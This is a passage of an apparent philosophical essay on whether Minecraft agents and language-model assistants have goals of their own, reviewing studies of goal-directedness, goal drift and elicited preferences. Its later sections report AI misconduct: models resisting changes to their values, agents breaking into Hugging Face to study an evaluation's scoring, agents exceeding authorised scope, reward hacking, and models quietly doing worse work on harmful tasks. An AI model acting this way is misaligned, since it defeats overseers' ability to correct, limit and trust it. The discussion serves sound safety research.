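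Building a tower shows the difference. Digging gains an empty-handed agent nothing at that moment, and matters only because the dirt makes it possible to build later. Suppose a finished tower earns one point 600 actions after a dig, and training discounts rewards by 0.999 per action, as VPT's did. The dig then gets credit of

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Cloning trains the network only to match the recorded action at each frame. The next recorded frame is the same whatever the network predicts, so its predictions have no consequences during training that it could learn from.

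By this criterion, the reward-trained versions of VPT and ROCKET-2 are agents and STEVE-1 is not. Whether a system chooses its own goal doesn't affect this classification, because users pick both ROCKET-2's target and STEVE-1's clip.

STEVE-1 is an imperfect example, because its training used hindsight relabelling and included frames of play by reward-trained agents. Even so, training corrected it only for failing to match the recorded key presses.

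Suppose someone cloned the reward-trained VPT so exactly that the copy pressed the same keys in every situation. Under this criterion, the original would be an agent and the copy wouldn't, though no experiment on their behaviour could tell them apart. A defender can reply that history often determines what a thing is for. A heart is for pumping blood because pumping is the reason hearts survived in evolution. Likewise, the original digs because digging was rewarded, and the copy digs because the original did. The two do dig for different reasons, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict what the copy will do next.

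*Agency as a functional kind (2026)* avoids the problem by defining agency by what a system can do now. The essential property is the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if the system took one action or another. An exact copy of a system would therefore count as an agent if the original did. The Sokoban agent that formed plans in its activations probably qualifies. Nobody has found such models in STEVE-1, and its failure to collect blocks for a tower is evidence that it lacks them, at least for tasks that take longer than a few seconds.

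### Agency as a profile

Another approach uses several dimensions instead of a single dividing line. On one such account, a system's agency depends on how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it affects the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. The table gives rough judgements of three Minecraft systems on these five features, based on the evidence about each system.

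| Feature | STEVE-1 | VPT rewarded for the diamond pickaxe | The Argon agents that beat the dragon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Fair over seconds, poor over minutes | High along the chain of items | High over a whole day |
| Autonomy | Follows whatever goal it receives | Needs no instruction, but pursues what the reward favoured | Received the final objective, chose many steps towards it |
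| Effect on the world | Direct, through the game's controls | Direct, through the game's controls | Through short programs that move the character |
| Long-term planning | No good evidence | Little evidence | Strong evidence |
| Acting for reasons | No good evidence | Unclear | Plausible |

The profile shows why people disagree about STEVE-1. An agent that digs on request will be fairly impressive to someone who cares about goal-directedness, but not to someone who cares about autonomy.

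A critic can object that a list of features doesn't settle whose goal a system is following. The best reply is that "one's own goal" may not refer to a single property, in which case there is nothing left to find out once we know where the system stands on each feature. But some features are more relevant to ownership than others. How directly a system affects the world seems irrelevant, since a paralysed person who gives orders can have goals of her own. We still need a way to tell which features matter, and a comparison with a person helps.

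### An employee with an assigned task

Suppose an archivist's manager asks her to catalogue a box of letters by Friday. She wouldn't have thought of it herself and has no special interest in the letters. Once she starts work, though, cataloguing them clearly seems to be one of her goals. The table compares her with STEVE-1 when a user has asked it to build a tower.

| | The archivist | STEVE-1 |
|---|---|---|
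| Other ends | Weighs the task against her other work, her pay and her evenings | Has default tendencies, such as opening the inventory, but no known way of weighing them against the request |
| Refusal | Can object, ask for more time or resign | Has no means of refusing, though its default behaviour sometimes wins |
| Persistence | Remembers the task the next morning | Receives the goal embedding afresh at every frame |
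| Choice of means | Finds a translator for a letter she can't read | Needs someone to tell it to get dirt first |

Removing these features one at a time shows which ones matter. If she were so loyal that she never refused anything, cataloguing the letters would still be her goal. It would also still be her goal if she became so absorbed in it that she had no other goals.

The other two features, persistence and choice of means, are harder to do without. If she forgot the task whenever her manager stopped repeating it, one would hesitate to say that she had taken it on. If she could make each movement only as her manager described it, the plan would be entirely the manager's. Persistence and choice of means therefore seem to matter more than refusal and other ends for whether she has the goal, while refusal and other ends bear more on whether she accepted it freely.

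Sigaud and colleagues describe a study of tutoring that suggests the same thing. Tutors helped 30 children with a construction task, and the researchers saw "not a single instance of what might be called blind matching behaviour", meaning that no child copied the tutor's movements without understanding what they were for. The goal came from the tutor, but the children worked out for themselves how to reach it, a step that behavioural cloning leaves out.

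Persistence needs careful treatment because people also rely on reminders. A woman with severe amnesia might write "catalogue the letters" in a notebook and read it every few minutes. She seems to have the goal, even though the notebook partly replaces her memory. STEVE-1's goal embedding resembles the notebook, except that the user holds it and can change it at any moment.

To measure how much of the goal STEVE-1 retains by itself, an experimenter could supply the instruction's embedding for ten seconds, remove it, and record how long the behaviour differs from the default. Since the network's memory covers only 6.4 seconds, the instruction could affect behaviour for longer than that only through changes the agent had already made to the world. For example, an agent in a half-dug hole might keep digging because the players in its training recordings usually did.

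Someone who thinks a goal must be self-chosen can reply that the archivist did choose, because she accepted a job that comes with assigned tasks. This works for her, but not for a conscript or a pupil whose school makes him learn a poem. They can pursue their assigned goals with persistence and ingenuity though they chose neither the goal nor the role. Even if they resent the goal, it is still theirs while they work towards it.

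### A generator that picks goals at random

The opposite case is a system that chooses its goals but doesn't seem to own them. STEVE-1 accepts text, so a programmer could add a few lines of code that pick one of its 11 test instructions every 30 seconds. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe language as a prime way for autotelic agents to set themselves goals, partly because an agent can combine known goals into new ones. A slightly longer program could also make new goals by shuffling the verbs and nouns in the instructions.

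If the generator counts as part of the agent, the agent selects its own goals. Colas and colleagues allow for agents that sample goals without any information about them, and note that many agents with external goals become autotelic once goal generation moves inside the agent. They apply this to Agent57, an algorithm that chooses at the start of each episode how much weight to give the game's reward and how much to give the agent's own curiosity. If the mechanism that makes this choice counts as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to its code.

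It seems unlikely that the generator makes the goals STEVE-1's own. The policy receives the same embeddings and presses the same keys as it would if a person had typed the sentences. If the archivist rolled a die to decide which box to open, the roll would serve her wish to get through the boxes without agonising over the order, whereas the generator's choice serves no aim.

Advocates of autotelic agents can reasonably answer that selecting goals is only the minimum. Colas and colleagues also want agents that learn to represent goals, measure their own progress and improve with practice, and STEVE-1 with a random goal generator does none of this. Teodorescu and colleagues add that an agent should avoid wasting effort on what it can't control, such as the colour of the sky. The generator would sometimes set changing the sky's colour as a goal, and STEVE-1 could not detect that it was making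 no progress.

This case is not a problem for the other positions, because they don't depend on the source of a goal. For an interpretationist, the sentence explains STEVE-1's behaviour as well as it did before. Butlin's criterion gives the same verdict because the training is unchanged. On the profile, only autonomy changes, rising slightly in a thin sense.

#### Drawing goals from GROOT's prior

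GROOT already has a goal prior, and software could draw goals from it instead of from a user's video. This would be better than choosing goals at random, because the choice would depend on the scene. An agent facing a tree, for example, would rarely get the goal of diving for seagrass.

The prior learned from recorded play, however, so a goal drawn from it is a guess at what a typical player would be doing. If GROOT had learned all its parts well, drawing goals in this way would give roughly the same behaviour as a policy that had no goal input at all:

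π(a | past) ≈ Σ_g p(g | past) · π(a | past, g).

Suppose the prior gives "chop" and "walk round" 50% each, and the policy attacks 90% of the time when the goal is "chop" and 10% of the time when it is "walk round". Overall, it attacks 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time. A policy cloned without goals from the same recordings should also attack about half the time, because about half the players did.

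Imitation could also produce some steadiness. Suppose the software draws a new goal every second. If the prior gave chopping a 50% chance each time, the agent would keep to that goal through two more draws only 25% of the time. But once the agent has stepped towards the trunk, the prior might give chopping a 90% chance, and the agent would keep to it 81% of the time. Chopping has become the most likely continuation because the agent's last step changed the scene, though an observer might see commitment in this.

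Drawing goals from the prior would therefore make GROOT select its goals much as VPT selects its activities. If VPT's tree-chopping doesn't show that VPT has chosen a goal of its own, drawing a goal from the prior wouldn't show that GROOT has either.

### Choosing for a reason

What the random generator lacks is a reason for its choice. Several of the methods that Colas and colleagues survey supply one by favouring goals that the agent is getting better at. One of them gives each goal the value

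v = (1 − SR) × LP,

where SR is the agent's success rate at the goal and LP is its learning progress, the size of the recent change in its competence. The table imagines a version of STEVE-1 that keeps learning as it plays. The first three success rates are those that Lifshitz and colleagues observed with video goals, and the learning progress is invented.

| Goal | Success rate | Learning progress | Value |
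|---|---|---|---|
| Dig a hole | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Collect seeds | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Break a flower | 20% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Change the colour of the sky | 0% | 0 | 0 |

This agent would mostly practise breaking flowers, and with good reason, because it has already mastered digging and cannot affect the sky. It seems much more like a chooser than the random generator does, but the programmer chose the formula. Other methods in the survey select goals of medium difficulty or goals unlike those already reached, and an agent using one of them might choose differently.

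Suppose the programmer lets the agent choose the formula as well. The agent then needs a standard for comparing formulas, and to choose that standard for a reason, it needs another standard. The series has to stop somewhere. If it stops at a random pick, the agent is in the same position as when the generator picked its goals. If it stops at a standard the agent simply has, some of its goals depend on something it didn't choose.

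Voyager's curriculum sets each new task, but every task it chooses serves a final goal that its designers gave it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that this goal was "to discover as many diverse things as possible" and to become the best Minecraft player in the world.

People's goals, like those of instruction-following agents, rest on things they didn't choose. Nobody chooses to be hungry or curious, and someone weighing two careers relies on values she mostly got from her upbringing. If a goal is one's own only when one has chosen everything it rests on, then nobody has any goals of their own, so anyone who thinks self-choice matters has to mean something weaker.

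Sigaud and colleagues do mean something weaker, since they model their agents on children, whose curiosity is built in. Their best reply to the regress is that an unchosen standard can still leave the agent a great deal to decide. A child's curiosity doesn't determine that the child will build a tower of blocks, and an agent that values learning progress will pick goals that its programmers never listed. An instruction to get dirt leaves the agent far less to decide.

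Those who start from living organisms reply instead that the series stops at the organism's need to keep itself going, which it didn't choose but which nobody imposed on it. One can object that evolution gave a bacterium its taste for sugar much as a reward function gave VPT its tendency to make iron pickaxes. They can answer that the taste for sugar helps keep the bacterium in existence, while a trained VPT goes on existing whether or not it finds iron.

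A person can also use some of her standards to revise others. The archivist may notice that her wish to please her manager is ruining her evenings, and decide to care less about her manager's approval. She relies on values she didn't choose, but she still makes the change herself, and for a reason. An autotelic agent updates its sampler, but in the methods described here the rule for updating it stays fixed. STEVE-1 has no such rule because it doesn't choose its goals.

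## What this suggests about language-model assistants

Lifshitz and colleagues based STEVE-1's training on that of instruction-following language models such as Alpaca, which a Stanford group produced in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's text predictor LLaMA. In both cases, training starts with a model that has learned to imitate a huge record of human activity, web text for LLaMA and web video for VPT. A short, cheap stage of further training then teaches the model to use one part of its input as an instruction. They argued that this stage had brought out abilities that language models already had, and expected it to do the same for VPT.

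A text predictor continues a document as one of the many people who wrote its training text might have, and those people wanted different things. It therefore has no single purpose in a conversation, just as VPT has none in a new Minecraft world. If instruction tuning only selected among the activities that the predictor can already imitate, an assistant would resemble STEVE-1. It would carry out the user's short requests, fall back on habits when a request was unusual, and need someone to break up long tasks. This described many assistants in 2023 fairly well, but developers have since changed how they build them.

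### Where the analogy breaks

Developers now also train assistants heavily by reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model writes a program or works through a maths problem, software checks the result, and training makes the steps that led to a correct result more likely. This is closer to the training of ROCKET-2, which was rewarded for reaching whichever target the user had marked, than to STEVE-1's imitation of recorded play.

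Assistants also have a trained character. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, note that developers often fine-tune models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may train them to give short answers and finish promptly. These are trained-in goals, since they influence behaviour whatever the user asks. STEVE-1 has habits left over from its training data, but nobody tried to give it a character, and it has no way to refuse a request.

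STEVE-1 also needed a person to tell it to collect dirt before building a tower. A language model can write out such steps for itself, as the four Argon agents did on their way to the Ender Dragon. But STEVE-1's software adds the goal embedding to every frame, so the goal stays in its input until the user changes it. A language-model agent usually reads its goal at the top of a transcript, which then fills up with everything the agent has done and read since. It may lose track of the goal after 100,000 tokens, which is hardly a concern for STEVE-1.

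### How much of its ability a model uses

STEVE-1 could dig and could build, but almost never turned a request for a tower into one. Everitt and colleagues tested whether language models also leave abilities unused when a goal calls for them. They define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system uses its abilities towards a given goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from random actions, and R* is the score the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A model with modest abilities can therefore score 1 if it uses them fully, and a highly capable one can score close to 0.

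The tests take place in a text game with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A measuring command returns a block's height with a random error of about 10%, and the model may repeat it without limit. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is off by 0.2 cm.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
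| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, without knowing their heights | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, while random errors disturb some moves and irrelevant text interrupts others | The same, and carrying out a plan |
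| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

To estimate R* for the first task, the researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 games in which a player makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skill would let it reach 17.3 cm on average, but its towers average only 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.78.

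Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it only had to report them. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built a poor pair of towers. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block in the game.

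The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when its system prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt said its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

The models may have fallen short because they made little effort, or because they were pursuing a second goal alongside the one in the prompt. Training to finish promptly, for example, would also discourage repeated measurement. Everitt and colleagues measured only directedness towards the goal in the prompt, and accept that goals learned in training may compete with it.

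The method also assumes that the model knows how the parts of a task fit together. In the logs, the language models nearly always knew this, though on most tasks they needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best.

A follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tests planning more directly. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Working back from the goal to a means was easy here because the model had the whole map and an explanation of the key, but STEVE-1 did nothing comparable with towers.

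The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. Keys in games and stories usually matter, so this looks like a habit from the training data, much like VPT opening village chests unprompted. The habit did little harm here, as success was 71% with the key and 76% without it, a gap that chance could easily produce.

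Probes also recovered a rough map from the network's activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves mostly fitted that map. This is some evidence that the network represents where its goal is, which nobody has shown for STEVE-1.

### Whether a model keeps its goal

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal while running a simulated investment fund. A system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Every quarter the agent received money and market news, then bought or sold stocks. Each stock offered either low emissions or high profits, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

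In one setting, emails and news articles promoted the other goal without instructing the agent to adopt it. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in a run under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal, with scores from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A firmer prompt, telling the agent that this was its only goal, reduced drift significantly in every case. With profit as the goal and the weaker prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than their smaller counterparts. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from the models' trained character, though Arike and colleagues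 say that differences in the messages' wording could also explain why profit-seeking agents drifted more.

In another setting, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while to serve its emissions goal later, and it had to notice when this phase was over and switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Models were more likely to keep old stocks that no longer suited the goal than to buy new ones that didn't suit it.

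Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message repeating a single token, most models drifted much less, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. They conclude that the agents tend to continue the pattern in their transcript, but call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

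A Minecraft policy does something similar when it continues a scene as a typical player would. The instruction and the recent history both make certain actions more probable, so a long record of profit-seeking can outweigh a sentence about emissions. Classifier-free guidance can strengthen the instruction's influence on STEVE-1, and the firmer prompt has a similar effect on the language-model agents.

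*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under the same kind of pressure, these models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did drift. Newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

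A further test changed the goal itself. After the agent had sought profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Only the agent's earlier behaviour and the messages in the transcript still pointed towards profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. By contrast, replacing STEVE-1's goal embedding removes the old goal, and training has prepared the policy for sudden changes.

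A later paper, *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of drift. In *commitment drift*, the intention is missing from later stages of the work, as when an agent forgets that it should reduce emissions. In *binding drift*, the agent still has the intention but loses the link between it and the objects it concerns, as when it remembers to reduce emissions but confuses which companies pollute.

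*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs. But in some runs, every model got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to the model running out of room for its transcript. A single successful run, even a long one, is therefore weak evidence of a stable goal.

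### Preferences that nobody asked for

An assistant that keeps to its assigned goal may also have preferences of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They drew the pairs from 500 outcomes and asked each question in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first option.

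They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x about 73% of the time. A good fit means that one ranking accounts for the choices.

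The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These models also chose their highest-ranked option over 60% of the time in open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. Some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

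Critics have mostly questioned what these rankings measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) had already found that survey-style tests of models' cultural values often lack systematic robustness checks. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026) asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the answers with those the models gave to the question on its own.

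The broad order of outcomes survived, but finer rankings moved, and the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. The way Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates helps to explain this. They fit the utility of N units of something as a ln N + b. If two goods share the same a, one unit of the first is worth

exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a]

units of the second. Moving b₁ − b₂ by only 0.9a multiplies the rate by about 2.5. Rates such as ten lives for one are thus much more fragile than the ranking behind them.

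When a model's answers change with context, it is risky to treat its answers to one form of question as its goals. The model may still have preferences. A speechwriter has preferences, but the choices they make for each client may reveal more about the client than about the speechwriter.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model's elicited preferences affect how well it works. They first confirmed that seven models made coherent choices, with the fitted rankings predicting 94% of new ones. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

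| What one prompt contained | What the other contained | Share of comparisons the first won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome that the model ranked high | An outcome that it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do its best | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" as a description of the writer | "Skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% |

A model's preferred outcome made no detectable difference to its work, while a direct appeal made a large one. The models did sometimes respond to information about the sponsor, writing worse when the money would do harm. This gives some support to the view that assigned goals guide these models far more than their preference rankings do, at least in writing tasks. It doesn't show what a model would do if it could bring about a preferred outcome itself. How researchers measure preferences also matters. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify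 LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than the preferences they state.

The best evidence of a goal that nobody gave a model is a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others, which Arike and colleagues cite. Language models in the experiment sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. This behaviour seems to require a goal learned in training that is strong enough to affect how a model responds to further training.

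### Overreach and independent objectives

Much of the troubling behaviour of agents can arise without any such goal. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer and found that, on average, they pursued an assigned task 80.8% of the time when it was unsafe or made no sense. Small models seldom finished these tasks, but only because they lacked the ability. An agent can evidently press on when it should stop and still not use its full ability, for example by measuring its blocks too few times, so disregard for limits and full use of ability are separate traits.

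METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Both cases could be *overreach*, in which an agent ignores limits for the sake of an assigned task. A builder who cuts through a neighbour's fence to finish on time has done wrong, but is not trying to take the neighbour's garden. An *independent objective* is one the agent pursues whether or not it helps with the task. Overreach may do as much damage, but clearer limits and better supervision may be enough for it, while an independent objective calls for changes to what training has produced. An experimenter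 can try to tell the two apart by changing the situation.

| Change | An agent that overreaches | An agent with an independent objective |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a task that the forbidden step doesn't help | Has no reason to take the step | May still take it |
| Add an easy, permitted way to do the task | Usually takes the permitted way | May still take the forbidden step |
| Cancel the task halfway | Stops | May continue |

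A third possible explanation is that reward training teaches an agent to seek a good score. ROCKET-2's targets changed from task to task, so no single target could become its fixed goal, but training always rewarded a good score. In Minecraft, a good score usually means the agent did the task, because the game records whether it reached the marked object. For programming and research tasks, software tests and judges only approximate what the developer wants, so an agent may learn to satisfy the checker instead. VPT, which reportedly collected unusable crafting tables, is a small example. Agents that break into a system to study its scoring would fit this explanation, but they could also just be eager to complete the evaluation. It would help to distinguish the two if researchers told agents that nothing will score their work and checked whether they still look for a scorer.

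### Which inferences carry over from Minecraft

STEVE-1 shows that a system can follow many goals competently while having no apparent aim beyond them. An assistant's skill at assigned work therefore isn't evidence that it has objectives of its own. STEVE-1 also isn't evidence that assistants lack such objectives, because their character training and outcome rewards could produce aims that imitating gameplay did not.

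The experimental lessons carry over best to assistants because they don't depend on how a system learned. Cai and colleagues' snowy plain showed that tests need scenes that suit several goals. Trhlik and colleagues used the same logic in reverse, keeping the question fixed and varying the task around it. Zhou and Ackerman changed only the promised outcome. A claim about an assistant's goal needs a comparison like these, because transcripts of purposeful behaviour will usually fit more than one goal.

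Minecraft agents and language-model assistants both have default behaviours that can make an action likely whatever the instruction. A language model also picks up habits from its own transcript, which grows during the task.

Conclusions about STEVE-1's limits don't carry over to language-model assistants, because STEVE-1 can do little with a distant goal, while language-model agents can pursue one objective for a day or more. STEVE-1's lack of long-term aims offers little reassurance about these agents, since it also lacks the abilities that such aims require.

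### Would a system with only given goals be safer?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes between a very capable AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one, which he calls a *genie*, and one that acts in the world indefinitely in pursuit of broad aims, which he calls a *sovereign*. STEVE-1 is a weak genie, and an AI with a standing mandate to improve public health would be a sovereign. The genie appears safer, because a person who dislikes the result can give a different command, and its designers don't have to specify everything that people value before switching it on.

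Bostrom thinks this advantage is smaller than it looks. A new command corrects a mistake only if the genie accepts it, and if completing the current command has become the genie's final goal, it has a reason to ignore any order to stop. The distinction also weakens as commands take longer to carry out. A user can redirect STEVE-1 at any moment, but Faldor and colleagues' agents worked for more than 27 hours on a single objective.

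*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that goals supplied by people can still lead to dangerous subgoals, because staying in operation and gaining resources or control may help a capable agent achieve whatever goal it is given. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, stating its uncertainty, but would not act on the world to achieve anything. It could also estimate whether another agent's planned action would cause harm, so that software could block the action.

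VPT suggests that the predictor in this proposal could be turned into an agent. VPT's network only predicts key presses, but it became an agent that chops down trees once software fed those predictions to the game in a loop. Someone could likewise ask a Scientist AI which step would most probably lead to some result, take that step, and ask again. A predictor's safety therefore depends partly on keeping it out of such loops, and people who want work done will have reasons to build them.

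Defenders of instruction-following can partly answer the worry about subgoals. Subgoals serve the task, so a short task with a definite end gives an agent little reason to gather power. Baker and colleagues stopped rewarding logs after the eighth, and an agent pursuing "eight logs" has much less use for a whole forest than one pursuing "as many logs as possible". But it could still go to great lengths to make sure it really had eight. People can also write instructions that limit how an agent does a task. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness, since making money is good but making it by fraud isn't. The results on overreach show that agents have not reliably respected such limits so far.

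Menon and colleagues raise the different concern that agents resistant to drift may also be harder to correct. At present, agents' inability to hold a goal for long limits the damage a deceptive one could do. But Menon and colleagues' own results suggest that an agent can resist drift without being harder to correct. GPT-5.1 kept to its goal under pressure, yet changed course at once when the researchers rewrote the system prompt. Users need an agent that ignores distractions but accepts a change from the person entitled to make it. However, the simulation gave GPT-5.1 no strong reason to resist the change, so this was only an easy test of that combination.

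An assistant with no aims except following commands would obey a malicious user. Developers therefore train assistants to refuse some requests, so a widely useful assistant is unlikely to have only the goals its users give it. Developers can still try to train in limits on the assistant's own actions instead of outcomes for it to pursue. For example, an assistant can refuse to help make a weapon without trying to stop everyone else from making one. Zhou and Ackerman's results for harmful outcomes show how this division could fail. Some models refused to write those entries. Even with the refusals excluded, the entries were worse than normal, although the models appeared to be doing the work. Unlike an open refusal, which shows the user where the limit is, quietly doing poorer work changes the outcome without the user's knowledge.
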